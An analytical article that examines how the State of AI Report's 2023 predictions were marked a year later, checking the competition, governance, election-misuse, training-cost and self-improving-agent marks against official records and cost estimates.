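# The State of AI Report's 2023 predictions for 2024 and how they were scored

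## The ten predictions and the marks their authors gave

The State of AI Report is a free survey of artificial intelligence that Nathan Benaich, founder of the venture capital firm Air Street Capital, has published as a slide deck every year since 2018. Each deck covers the year's research, business, politics and safety work and ends with predictions for the next twelve months, which the following year's deck marks. The sixth edition, dated 12 October 2023 (the 2023 edition), made ten predictions, which had to come true before the next edition. The seventh, dated 10 October 2024 (the 2024 edition), marked five of them YES, three NO and two "~", meaning partly right.

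Benaich (2023) wrote in the *State of AI Report* that the purpose of the yearly review is "to keep us honest". Benaich also wrote, in a look back over the first five years on the firm's blog, Air Street Press, that producing the report forces the team to think about what is ahead.

Until 2022 Benaich had a co-author, the investor Ian Hogarth, who then left to lead the UK government's Frontier AI Taskforce. The launch letter, Air Street Press' *Welcome to the State of AI Report* (2023), instead credits three colleagues from Air Street: Othmane Sebbouh, Corina Gurau and Alex Chalmers. Only Benaich and Chalmers signed the 2024 edition, so two of the four people who made the predictions also marked them. Both decks carry a notice that the authors invest in or advise companies whose work they cite. On the website, State of AI Report's *About The State of AI* describes the publication as "independent"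 and distinguishes it from reports that vendors sponsor. Air Street's business is buying stakes in AI companies, so the report is independent in a narrower sense than a reader might assume.

The table lists the ten predictions from Benaich's October 2023 slide, with the slide's own words in quotation marks. Each prediction's mark comes from the scorecard, a slide in the 2024 *State of AI Report* where Benaich and Chalmers (2024) marked each prediction and gave a line of evidence.

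| No. | Prediction, October 2023 | Mark, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "A Hollywood-grade production makes use of generative AI for visual effects". | YES |
| 2 | A "generative AI media company" comes under investigation "for its misuse" in the "2024 US election circuit". | partial |
| 3 | "Self-improving AI agents crush SOTA in a complex environment", such as an AAA game, the use of tools or science. | NO |
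| 4 | "Tech IPO markets unthaw" and at least one AI-focused company, such as Databricks, has a "major listing". | partial |
| 5 | "The GenAI scaling craze" leads a group to spend more than $1 billion "to train a single large-scale model". | NO |
| 6 | "The US's FTC or UK's CMA investigate the Microsoft/OpenAI deal on competition grounds". | YES |
| 7 | "We see limited progress on global AI governance beyond high-level voluntary commitments". | YES |
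| 8 | "Financial institutions launch GPU debt funds to replace VC equity dollars for compute funding". | NO |
| 9 | "An AI-generated song breaks into" the top ten of the Billboard Hot 100 or "the Spotify Top Hits 2024". | YES |
| 10 | As the volume and cost of inference "grow significantly", a large AI company, for example OpenAI, "acquires an inference-focused AI chip company". | YES |

In the predictions, "GenAI" is generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. "SOTA" is the state of the art, the best result reported on a task, and an "AAA game" is a big-budget video game. An IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the public. The FTC (Federal Trade Commission) and the CMA (Competition and Markets Authority) are the American and British competition regulators. GPUs are the chips on which developers train and run AI models. Prediction 8 is that lenders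 would finance GPUs with loans, whereas start-ups had been paying for them by selling shares to venture capitalists (VCs). Inference is running a trained model to answer requests.

The list may have changed shortly before publication. Perrigo (2023), in *How the AI Landscape Has Shifted Over the Past Year*, previewed the report for TIME just before its release and listed six of its predictions. Five match the published slide, but the sixth, that enforcement problems would keep the EU's AI Act from becoming a widely adopted model of regulation, is not among the ten. It most likely came from an early draft, and nobody has marked it.

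### Hit rates and marking rules

Five of the ten predictions received a YES, which gives a score of 50%. Counting each partial as half a success raises the score to (5 + 2 × 0.5) / 10, or 60%. The State of AI Report publishes the counts for every year on a web page about its accuracy, through the 2026 edition, which came out on 8 October 2026 and marked the 2025 predictions. Each year's percentage of YES marks can be calculated from these counts.

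| Predictions made in | Marked | YES | Partial | NO | YES only | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38% | 44% |
| 2019 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 2020 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 63% | 69% |
| 2021 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 2022 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 56% | 61% |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2024 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2025 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |
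| All | 69 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |

By this measure the 2023 set is ordinary, within three points of the full record on either count. The authors gave only eight partials in the first seven sets together but five in the 2025 set alone, so the choice of how to count them matters more now than it did. The site has not always counted them the same way. Its State of AI Report predictions page, which keeps the running record, has shown "66% with partial credit" for the first 59 marks, while the accuracy page gives 59% for the same marks. The higher figure comes from treating a partial as a full success (39 of 59), and the 2023 set scores 70% when counted that way. In the launch letters Benaich has used the least flattering count, giving 5/9 for the 2022 predictions and, in Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025), 5/10 for those of 2024.

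The accuracy page also sets out the marking rules. Each prediction should be something a reader can check within about a year: a named event, a threshold, a deadline. The authors mark their own predictions and give a one-line reason for each mark. A partial means that the prediction got the direction right but missed a specific condition, such as the size of an event or the company behind a trend. The authors promise never to edit a prediction's wording after publication and never to change a mark quietly, and they tell readers to treat the partials "with appropriate suspicion". The scorecard and the predictions page agree on every mark for the ten 2023 predictions, but the scorecard adds the words "or builds" to prediction 10, which were not in the October 2023 version. A strict reading ignores such additions and judges a prediction only by its original wording and by events inside the window.

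The marks depend heavily on the one-year deadline. In 2018 the authors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked it a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. They still count it as a real miss, because a forecast has to be able to be wrong about timing. That is the right rule for dated predictions, but it means that a prediction can be marked NO despite a sound view of where things were going, or YES because of lucky timing.

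### Which subjects the ten cover

The predictions page tags each of the ten 2023 predictions by topic: three are Policy, two Research, two Investment, two Media and one Hardware. None is tagged Safety, which is odd because the report had a whole section on safety and its summary said that the debate on existential risk, the risk that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, had reached the mainstream. The previous year's report made two predictions in this area. The first, that an elected politician in the UK, the US or the EU would back a proposal to regulate the most ambitious AI laboratories like biosafety laboratories, was marked NO. The second was that more than $100 million would go into "dedicated AI Alignment organisations", alignment being the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. It was marked YES because Anthropic had raised up to $4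 billion. Anthropic does safety research, but it also builds and sells some of the most capable models on the market, so a stricter judge might have counted only money that went to groups that do nothing but alignment.

The 2023 list had no prediction about safety. The closest was prediction 7, on global governance, followed by the election prediction. In the letter that launched the 2024 edition, Air Street Press' *The State of AI Report 2024* (2024), the report's authors conceded that they had overestimated how quickly some research would prove itself, but thought they had done better on industry and policy. The marks support their view on policy, since the three predictions about regulators and governments earned two YES marks and a partial. The two predictions about technical progress and the scale of training both earned a NO.

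That is weak evidence of lasting skill. The State of AI Report scores its Policy predictions from 2018 to 2024 at 67% with half credit, but there were only six, three of them from the 2023 list. Media also scores 67%, on three predictions, and its only two successes are the film and the song in the table above, so an error in either mark would also change the Media figure for the whole period. The report rates its predictions over the same period as better on what technologists will build than on what dealmakers and governments will do within a year, which is nearly the reverse of the 2023 results.

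### What is missing without probabilities

The authors attached no probability to any of the ten predictions, so nobody can measure how well calibrated they were. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.

An invented example shows how much this hides. Five forecasters all publish these ten predictions, and each also writes down a probability for every one. The two partials count as not having come true. The Brier score, a common measure of such forecasts, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better.

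| Probabilities stated in advance | Successes expected | Successes | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on all ten | 5 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 90% on all ten | 9 | 5 | 0.41 |
| 20% on all ten | 2 | 5 | 0.34 |
| 80% on the five that came true, 20% on the rest | 5 | 5 | 0.04 |
| 20% on the five that came true, 80% on the rest | 5 | 5 | 0.64 |

All five have a hit rate of 50% and are consistent with the published record. The second is badly overconfident and the third is underconfident. The fourth could tell likely events from unlikely ones, while the fifth ranked them in reverse.

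The State of AI Report argues on its accuracy page that a coin flip is the wrong standard for its hit rate, because most of its predictions concern events that seldom happen in a given year, and that predicting "nothing unusual" would score well while telling readers nothing. The argument is fair for a billion-dollar model or a chart hit, where one success in three might be impressive. It does not fit prediction 7, which says that governments will go on much as before. A YES on that prediction counts as much in the total as a YES on the song, though few people would have given the two the same odds in October 2023.

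Ten predictions are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If each had an independent 60% chance of coming true, five or fewer would succeed about 37% of the time, and with a 40% chance, five or more would succeed just as often. Even the full record of 69 predictions gives the underlying rate only to within about 12 percentage points either way.

Outsiders have supplied some of the missing probabilities. On Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, traders in the market *SoAI 23 3/10* at one point gave prediction 3 a 42% chance. The authors later marked it NO, which gives the traders a Brier score of 0.18 on that question, slightly better than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would have earned. But the market's outcome depended largely on the authors' own mark, so the 42% was partly a bet on how they would judge. For the next year's list, the organiser of Manifold's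 *10 x State of AI Report 2024 Predictions about 2025* promised to follow the authors' rulings strictly. The predictions page now invites readers to vote on the open predictions, so later sets will have the crowd estimate that the 2023 set lacks.

Market prices provide a baseline for judging a hit rate. *2024 ACX Predictions* reports winning 30 of 42 prediction markets, or 71%, at prices that implied about 58%. The 13-point gap could reflect skill or a lucky year.

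### What outsiders made of the marking

Press coverage of the 2024 edition mostly repeated the marks. In *OpenAI's lead over other AI companies has largely vanished*, Kahn (2024) reported in Fortune which predictions Benaich "got right" and which were wrong, listed the film and governance predictions among the successes, and did not dispute any of the marks. *A Year of Contending Forces*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, praised the authors as "self-critical enough to evaluate their own accuracy". But that article names Hogarth as co-author of the 2024 edition, two years after Hogarth's last one, so it is weak evidence that anyone had read the slides closely.

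More considered opinions came in October 2025, when the authors marked a different ten predictions, made in 2024. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, thought the marking was harsh. In his view, several of the NOs were borderline, and the authors could have claimed seven or eight out of ten without much complaint. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called the result tough but fair and said it gave grounds to trust the authors' marking in future. These opinions are some evidence of how the authors tend to mark, but they don't establish whether the five YES marks given in 2024 were earned.

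Outside readers also disagreed about how hard the predictions made in 2025 were. DeepLearning.AI's writers said in *The Year AI Went Industrial* that they seemed mostly "matters of course", while Mowshowitz found them aggressive. A year later, the report's authors gave that list two YES marks, the fewest of any set.

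## Official records: the competition, global governance and election predictions

Anyone can check three of the ten marks against government records: the YES on competition, the YES on global governance and the partial on election misuse. The records support both YES marks, though the competition prediction came true partly by luck and the governance prediction partly because it was loosely worded. The election prediction should have been marked NO instead of partial.

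### The Microsoft–OpenAI inquiries

Prediction 6 was that either the American FTC or the British CMA would "investigate the Microsoft/OpenAI deal on competition grounds". State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), the current version of the predictions page, justifies the YES in one line: both regulators are investigating the partnership.

Microsoft invested in OpenAI but never bought it, putting in $1 billion in 2019, a further sum in 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. In return it received an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology and became the exclusive supplier of its computing power. The 2019 and 2021 agreements also allowed Microsoft to appoint a director to the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent, but it never used this right, and the 2023 agreements did not include it. Such a deal is awkward for a competition authority because merger law is concerned with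 one company taking control of another.

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the decision that ended the case, distinguishes three levels of control under British law. An investor with "material influence" can sway a company's policy, one with "de facto control" can determine it, and one with a controlling interest owns the right to do so. Moving up a level can count as a new merger if the target's UK turnover or the two companies' combined share of supply is large enough. The CMA believed that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, and Microsoft agreed. It was too late to review that, so the case depended on whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

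Before the prediction came out, Microsoft had sent the CMA a briefing note in February 2023 about its new agreement with OpenAI, and the CMA had decided not to investigate. On 17 November 2023, five weeks after the 2023 edition appeared, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and offered a job to any OpenAI employee who wanted one. Four days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. The CMA thought Microsoft might have played an important part in this, and on 8 December it publicly invited comments on whether the partnership had become a merger it could review.

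The CMA's records differ on whether this was an investigation. On its case page, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), the CMA asked for comments "in advance of the CMA's formal investigation starting" and dated the launch of the merger inquiry to 4 March 2025, one day before the decision. In the decision, it wrote that it had "opened its investigation on 8 December 2023".

The conflict is mostly about procedure. A formal launch starts a statutory time limit of 40 working days, and the CMA often does much of its work before then. In this case it did nearly all of it before the launch. By 20 December 2023 OpenAI had answered a notice under section 109 of the Enterprise Act, which lets the CMA compel people to hand over information. The CMA was therefore already using compulsory powers to find out about one named deal, which is an investigation in any ordinary sense of the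 word.

The American procedure was looser. On 25 January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Alphabet (Google's parent company) to supply information about three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The companies had 45 days to respond. The FTC asked for the agreements, the strategic reasons for them, the companies' own analyses of the effect on competition, and details of how much say the investors had over product releases and governance.

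The FTC acted under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel companies to answer questions for a study. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) notes that such studies need no "specific law enforcement purpose" and does not assess whether anyone broke the law. It also describes the CMA's invitation to comment as an initial step before any formal investigation, so on a strict legal reading neither agency had a formal case open during the window.

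The prediction was not written in legal terms, though, and reporters at the time did not make the distinction. O'Brien (2024), in the Associated Press story *Lina Khan takes on AI with FTC inquiry into Microsoft’s OpenAI partnership*, wrote that American enforcers were "opening an investigation". Even if only enforcement cases count and the FTC study is excluded, the CMA's inquiry is enough for the YES. The authors' claim that both regulators were investigating slightly overstates what the FTC was doing. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* later described the events more exactly, saying that the CMA began examining whether there was a merger to review and that the FTC issued orders covering the OpenAI investment along with others.

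It is harder to say how much credit the State of AI Report deserves. The British inquiry followed from a boardroom crisis that few people outside OpenAI could have expected in October 2023. But the FTC began its study after press reports in late 2023 about the size of the cloud companies' investments, and the European Commission and the French competition authority started asking about the same deals in January and February 2024. With so many agencies interested, some inquiry was likely even if OpenAI's board had not fired Altman.

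The British case ended on 5 March 2025, after almost fifteen months. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI but did not control its commercial policy, and that it therefore had no jurisdiction. The CMA gave heavy weight to recent changes. In January 2025 Microsoft had given up much of its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power in exchange for a right of first refusal on new capacity, which made OpenAI less dependent on it. The CMA did not decide whether the partnership harmed competition, and it said its decision should not be read as finding no such concerns.

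The FTC published its staff report in January 2025. Staff found that the cloud companies had gained equity, shares of revenue and some rights of consultation and control. They also found that the AI developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investor's cloud services. The FTC listed three possible harms: rivals might find it harder to get computing power and engineers, the developers might find it harder to change suppliers, and the investors might see sensitive information unavailable to their competitors. The commissioners voted 5–0 to release the report, though two dissented from parts of it.

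A real US enforcement investigation came too late to count. In late November 2024, seven weeks after the window closed, Fortune (2024) reported that the FTC had sent Microsoft a demand for information hundreds of pages long. Officials had already spent more than a year on informal interviews, so this work overlapped with the window, but nobody outside the agency could have used it to score the prediction.

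About a third of the questions concerned AI, according to *Trump's FTC moves ahead with broad Microsoft antitrust probe* (Nylen, Sisco and Bass, 2025). The FTC was worried that Microsoft had cut back its own AI projects after investing in OpenAI, which would have removed a potential competitor. It had also been examining whether the two companies had structured the deal as a partnership to avoid a merger investigation. The inquiry continued after the change of administration. Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the FTC was sending demands to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors, mostly about software licensing and the bundling of AI and security products into Windows and Office. The FTC had not decided whether to bring a case.

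### Global governance and the treaty missing from the scorecard

Prediction 7 was that the world would see "limited progress on global AI governance beyond high-level voluntary commitments". In the 2023 edition, Benaich described countries dividing into regulatory camps while global governance moved more slowly and the largest AI companies stepped in to fill the gap. The companies' main contribution by then was a set of voluntary promises they had made to the White House in July 2023. Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, three weeks after the report came out.

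The State of AI Report scored the governance prediction YES because the commitments made at Bletchley and at the next summit, in Seoul, "remain voluntary and high-level". That is right about Bletchley. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration together with the EU in November 2023. They agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, and resolved to study the risks together, develop their own policies and meet again. The declaration did not require any of them to pass a law or open a laboratory to inspection.

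The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are also voluntary, but they are more specific than "high-level" suggests. Sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, with thresholds for the risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. No government had promised anything so specific at Bletchley. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and nobody can penalise it for breaking its commitments.

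The scorecard omits the strongest counterexample to the governance prediction, a binding treaty on AI that the Council of Europe opened for signature on 5 September 2024, five weeks before the scorecard came out. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. The EU and nine states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and Norway, signed on the first day.

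The treaty drafted by the Council of Europe (2024) requires every party to ensure that AI use by public authorities, and by companies acting for them, respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks, with testing before first use "where appropriate". They must provide an effective remedy to people whose rights an AI system violates, and set up an independent body to oversee compliance. They must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each party must report on what it has done.

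These duties are legally binding but weak. Most of the articles require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government that thinks its existing laws are good enough can rely on them. For private companies, a state can choose between applying the treaty's principles and taking "other appropriate measures". The treaty does not cover national defence, states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it mostly exempts research on systems not yet available for use. It creates no court and no fines, and parties that disagree about how to interpret it must settle the dispute through negotiation or other peaceful means.

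The treaty also binds nobody until it enters into force, just over three months after its fifth ratification, provided at least three of the five are by member states of the Council of Europe. Nobody had ratified it by the end of the window. The Council of Europe (2026) reported the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed no other, although the signatories had grown to twenty states and the EU. Even if four more ratifications had arrived that week, the treaty could not have entered into force before February 2027.

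The treaty's reach is also limited. China and India have not signed it. A state outside the Council of Europe that took no part in the drafting can join only after the treaty is in force, and only with the consent of every party.

The EU AI Act became law on 1 August 2024, within the prediction window. It is binding, with fines for companies that break it, and it applies to companies anywhere in the world that sell or deploy AI systems in the EU. But it is not global governance in the sense of rules that governments make together, because the EU wrote it for its own market and no other country has agreed to anything through it. When the EU ratified the treaty, it declared that it would apply the treaty's principles to private companies through the AI Act.

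The YES holds on a strict reading, because no international agreement specific to AI bound any state on 10 October 2024. The State of AI Report should still have mentioned the treaty. Ten signatures on a finished legal text go beyond a voluntary commitment, and they would count against the prediction if it didn't include the word "limited". A prediction that no binding AI treaty would be in force by October 2024 would have come true, but a prediction that no government would sign one by then would have failed.

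Later events have mostly supported the prediction. The United States and Britain declined to sign even the voluntary declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025. On 9 November 2026 six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. It has no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), and the United States and China did not sign. Two weeks later, three years after the prediction, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

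None of this makes the prediction bold, even by the authors' own standard, but *The Calls We Got Right* includes it next to the forecast that NVIDIA's purchase of the chip designer Arm would collapse.

There is a fair case for giving the authors credit. They predicted declarations, and they were right about Bletchley and the eleven months that followed, although there were reasons to expect more. In the middle of 2023 OpenAI's leaders were proposing an international agency for advanced AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Guterres had welcomed the idea. The British government was promoting its summit as the place where the world would start to act on the risks. Anyone who took all this at face value could have expected a standing institution with some powers, or at least negotiations to create one.

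How informative this prediction was depends on how likely people already thought the outcome was. One standard measure is the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability. If informed readers thought limited progress was 90% likely, learning that it had happened gave them 0.15 bits of information. At 60% the figure is 0.74 bits, and at 20% it is 2.3. A figure near the bottom of that range seems right, because international agreements usually take years, and the Council of Europe's own treaty needs more than two years just to collect its ratifications. The prediction was useful mainly as a correction to that month's publicity, since the history of diplomacy already suggested that progress would be slow.

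### Election misuse and the New Hampshire robocall

Prediction 2 was that a generative AI media company would be investigated for its misuse in the 2024 American elections. This most naturally means that the authorities would investigate the company because someone had misused its product. The authors marked the prediction a partial, explaining, "Not yet, but there's still time". They wrote that 26 days before the 5 November vote, and the predictions page still says it two years later.

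"Not yet" is an odd reason for half a success. The authors have used it for other predictions, with a different result.

| Prediction, and the year they made it | Authors' reason | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic publishes research on the level of the leading labs (2021) | "Not yet." | NO |
| Self-improving agents beat the state of the art (2023) | "Not yet, despite promising work on open-endedness." | NO |
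| A group spends over $1 billion on one training run (2023) | "Not quite yet — let's give it another year." | NO |
| A video game built around generative AI breaks out (2024) | "Not yet." | NO |
| A generative AI media company is investigated over the election (2023) | "Not yet, but there's still time." | partial |

The time remaining should not have mattered, since a prediction had to come true before the next edition. But the report comes out in October and Americans vote in November, so the authors always score election forecasts a few weeks before the vote. This happened again in 2026, when they gave a partial mark to a prediction that opposition to data centres would sway that year's midterm elections, because the results were not yet in.

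The episode that came closest to fulfilling the prediction took place in New Hampshire. On 21 January 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary, thousands of voters received an automated phone call that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and urged Democrats to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the call and paid a magician to make the recording with voice-cloning software from the company ElevenLabs.

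ElevenLabs fits the phrase "generative AI media company" about as well as any firm could, and officials did investigate the call, but they pursued Kramer and the carrier, Lingo Telecom, instead. New Hampshire's attorney general traced the calls and charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. A jury acquitted Kramer in June 2025. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone networks, fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 for faking the number that appeared on voters' phones. Lingo Telecom agreed in August 2024 to pay $1 million for vouching for the number without proper checks.

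All of these cases rest on laws about voters and telephones. They depend on who placed the call and who let it onto the network, which a prosecutor can establish without deciding whether ElevenLabs should have blocked a clone of the president's voice. An investigation of the company would have had to examine its safeguards and what it knew about its customers, and no authority is known to have opened one. ElevenLabs suspended the account responsible, and there are no further consequences for the company on the public record.

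Other officials went no further than writing letters. In August 2024 the chief election officials of five states wrote to Elon Musk because Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, had given users false information about ballot deadlines. They asked for a fix and got one. xAI is also a weak fit for the prediction's term "media company". No investigation of an AI company over election misuse became public in the remaining 26 days either, so the extra time the authors allowed themselves would not have changed the result.

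The State of AI Report could have defended its partial mark better by citing the robocall. Its rules allow half credit for the right trend through the wrong actor. Within the prediction window, someone used a generative AI tool to deceive voters, state and federal authorities investigated, and the federal regulator fined Kramer. With that evidence, a reader could have accepted the mark as lenient but reasoned.

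Benaich and Chalmers's own evidence on elections further weakens the case. In the 2024 edition, they concluded that the effects people had expected AI to have on elections had yet to appear at any scale. This doesn't contradict the prediction, which was about an investigation, because a single bad incident can prompt one. But regulators have little reason to investigate the makers of the tools when there is little misuse.

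On a strict reading, the mark should be NO. That change would lower the 2023 set's score from 60% to 55% with half credit, and the report's score on policy predictions from 67% to 58%.

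## Cost estimates and test results: the billion-dollar model and self-improving agents

Both predictions about AI capability were marked NO. No official document can confirm or overturn either mark, because companies seldom publish what it cost to train a model and researchers have no agreed test for whether an agent is "self-improving". The NO on the billion-dollar model is right if the money must be spent on a single training run, but probably wrong if buying the chips counts. The NO on self-improving agents is also right, although one system from July 2024 came closer to meeting the prediction than the State of AI Report's explanation suggests.

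### What the billion dollars has to cover

Prediction 5 was that a group would spend more than $1 billion "to train a single large-scale model". The narrowest reading includes only the cost of the final run, the computation that produces the finished model. A wider one adds earlier experiments, failed runs and the salaries of the staff involved. The widest also includes the full price of the chips, which the developer keeps using afterwards.

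The most careful public estimates during the window came out in May 2024, in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024). The researchers studied 45 models, each among the ten largest by training computation when it was released. In their preferred method, they started with the purchase price of the chips, servers and networking equipment and assumed that this hardware loses about 28% of its value a year. They then added the value lost during the hours used for the final training run to the cost of electricity. By this method, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost about $40 million, more than any other announced model. The cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016.

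Cottier and colleagues also priced the runs at cloud rental rates, which gave figures about twice as high on average. They estimated the whole development cost for four models, including GPT-4, whose hardware portion came to $90 million. Since hardware made up 47–65% of the total for the models they studied, developing GPT-4 probably cost between $140 million and $190 million. Buying the hardware outright would have cost about $800 million.

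| What counts as spending | GPT-4 | Growth per year | Trend reaches $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run, share of hardware value plus energy | $40 million | 2.4 times | November 2026 |
| Final run at cloud rental prices | about $80 million | 2.6 times | November 2025 |
| Whole development, including staff | $140–190 million | 2.4 times (assumed) | first half of 2025 |
| Purchase of the hardware | $800 million | 2.5 times | June 2023 |

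The dates come from extending each trend forward from GPT-4's release. In the first row, $1 billion is 25 times $40 million, so at growth of 2.4 times a year, costs take ln 25 / ln 2.4, or about 3.7 years, to reach it. The result is rough because the 95% confidence interval for the growth rate, 2.0 to 3.1, puts the date anywhere from January 2026 to November 2027. The cost estimate for a single model could also be wrong by a factor of three or four, and a threefold error moves the date by another 15 months.

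Even so, the prediction was clearly early on the narrow reading. The trend implied that the largest training run would cost about $160 million by October 2024, and a billion-dollar run would have cost about six times that.

On the widest reading, which counts the full purchase price of the training cluster, the prediction had probably come true. By September 2024 Elon Musk's xAI had switched on a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which it used to train its model Grok-3. At $25,000 each, a low price for an H100, the chips alone would have cost $2.5 billion. Epoch AI, the research group where most of the 2024 cost study's authors worked, also uses the cluster's purchase price to measure investment in the largest run when it projects future models. But xAI could train many models on the same chips, so it's a stretch to say that it spent the whole sum on one. Counting this way would also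 make the prediction nearly worthless, since the trend had passed $1 billion four months before it was made.

The best evidence against the NO is a mid-2024 podcast interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that some models then in training cost "more like a billion" dollars, as Shibu (2024) reported in *How Much Does It Cost to Develop and Train AI?* Amodei didn't name the models or say what the figure included. Anthropic's own next releases were much cheaper. The company told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", according to a note by Mollick quoted in a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). If another company was spending $1 billion on a run that summer, it has never said so, and the prediction may have come true without outsiders being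 able to tell.

### Has anyone crossed the line since?

The State of AI Report's accuracy page now describes the billion-dollar prediction as "overtaken by events", but it doesn't name a model or specify which costs it counts.

OpenAI's spending shows how much that choice matters. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the company spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of all the models it released, including GPT-4.5. Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their spending when they went public, and final runs made up about 23% and 12% of it, respectively. If OpenAI's 10% share applied to each model, any model whose final run cost more than $100 million would have cost more than $1 billion in total. By that measure, OpenAI very likely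 passed the threshold in 2024, though outsiders can't tell how much of the experimental spending went to each model.

The highest detailed estimate for a single final training run is about half the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that xAI spent $490 million training Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. It multiplied 246 million chip-hours by a rental price of about $2 an hour, and got the same answer by adding the hardware's depreciation to the cost of electricity. Both methods rely on the same chip-hour figure, which Epoch AI inferred from vague public statements by xAI, so their agreement doesn't test that figure.

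Growth in the size of training runs also slowed for a time. OpenAI probably used less computation for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario AI 2027, guessed with "extremely wide uncertainty" in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that no leading company had yet done a run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's. That guess seems to conflict with Epoch AI's list of large models, where Grok-3 has about seven times the computation of GPT-4.5. However, the GPT-4.5 figure is weak, because Epoch AI inferred it from test scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average.

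Up to July 2026 the published estimates were still below $1 billion. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the costliest run month by month in Epoch AI's database, which covers only some models. The record was then in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4. Jeetu Patel, the president of Cisco, gave a higher figure of $3 billion to $5 billion for training a frontier model, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时*. But Cisco sells networking equipment to data centres and doesn't train such models, and Patel's figure came without a breakdown.

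A billion-dollar final run in 2026 is nevertheless likely. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so such a run would use about a tenth of that. Much of the spending goes on serving customers, however, and no company has confirmed a run of that size. "Overtaken by events" is fair for the cost of developing a model and a reasonable guess for the cost of the final run, but neither cost reached $1 billion clearly enough or soon enough to change the prediction's score.

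### Which systems count as self-improving

Prediction 3 was that "self-improving AI agents" would "crush" the best existing results in a complex environment. People use "self-improving" to describe agents that rewrite their own code or build up a library of skills while the model inside them stays fixed, models that developers train on the best of their own outputs, and AI that speeds up the human researchers who build the next model.

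Training on a model's own outputs is too low a bar, because DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had learned Go entirely from games against itself in 2017. If building a library of skills were enough, the prediction would also have come true before it was made. In May 2023, five months before the prediction, researchers from Nvidia and several universities published Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. It uses GPT-4 to write small programs, keeps those that work and reuses them for harder tasks. Voyager found 3.3 times as many different items as earlier agents and reached some milestones up to 15 times faster.

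Benaich and Chalmers marked the prediction NO on the scorecard "despite promising work on open-endedness, including strong game performance", but didn't name a system. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed defining a system as open-ended if an observer finds that it keeps producing things that are both new and possible to learn from. Such a system could go on finding harder problems for itself after solving the ones its makers set.

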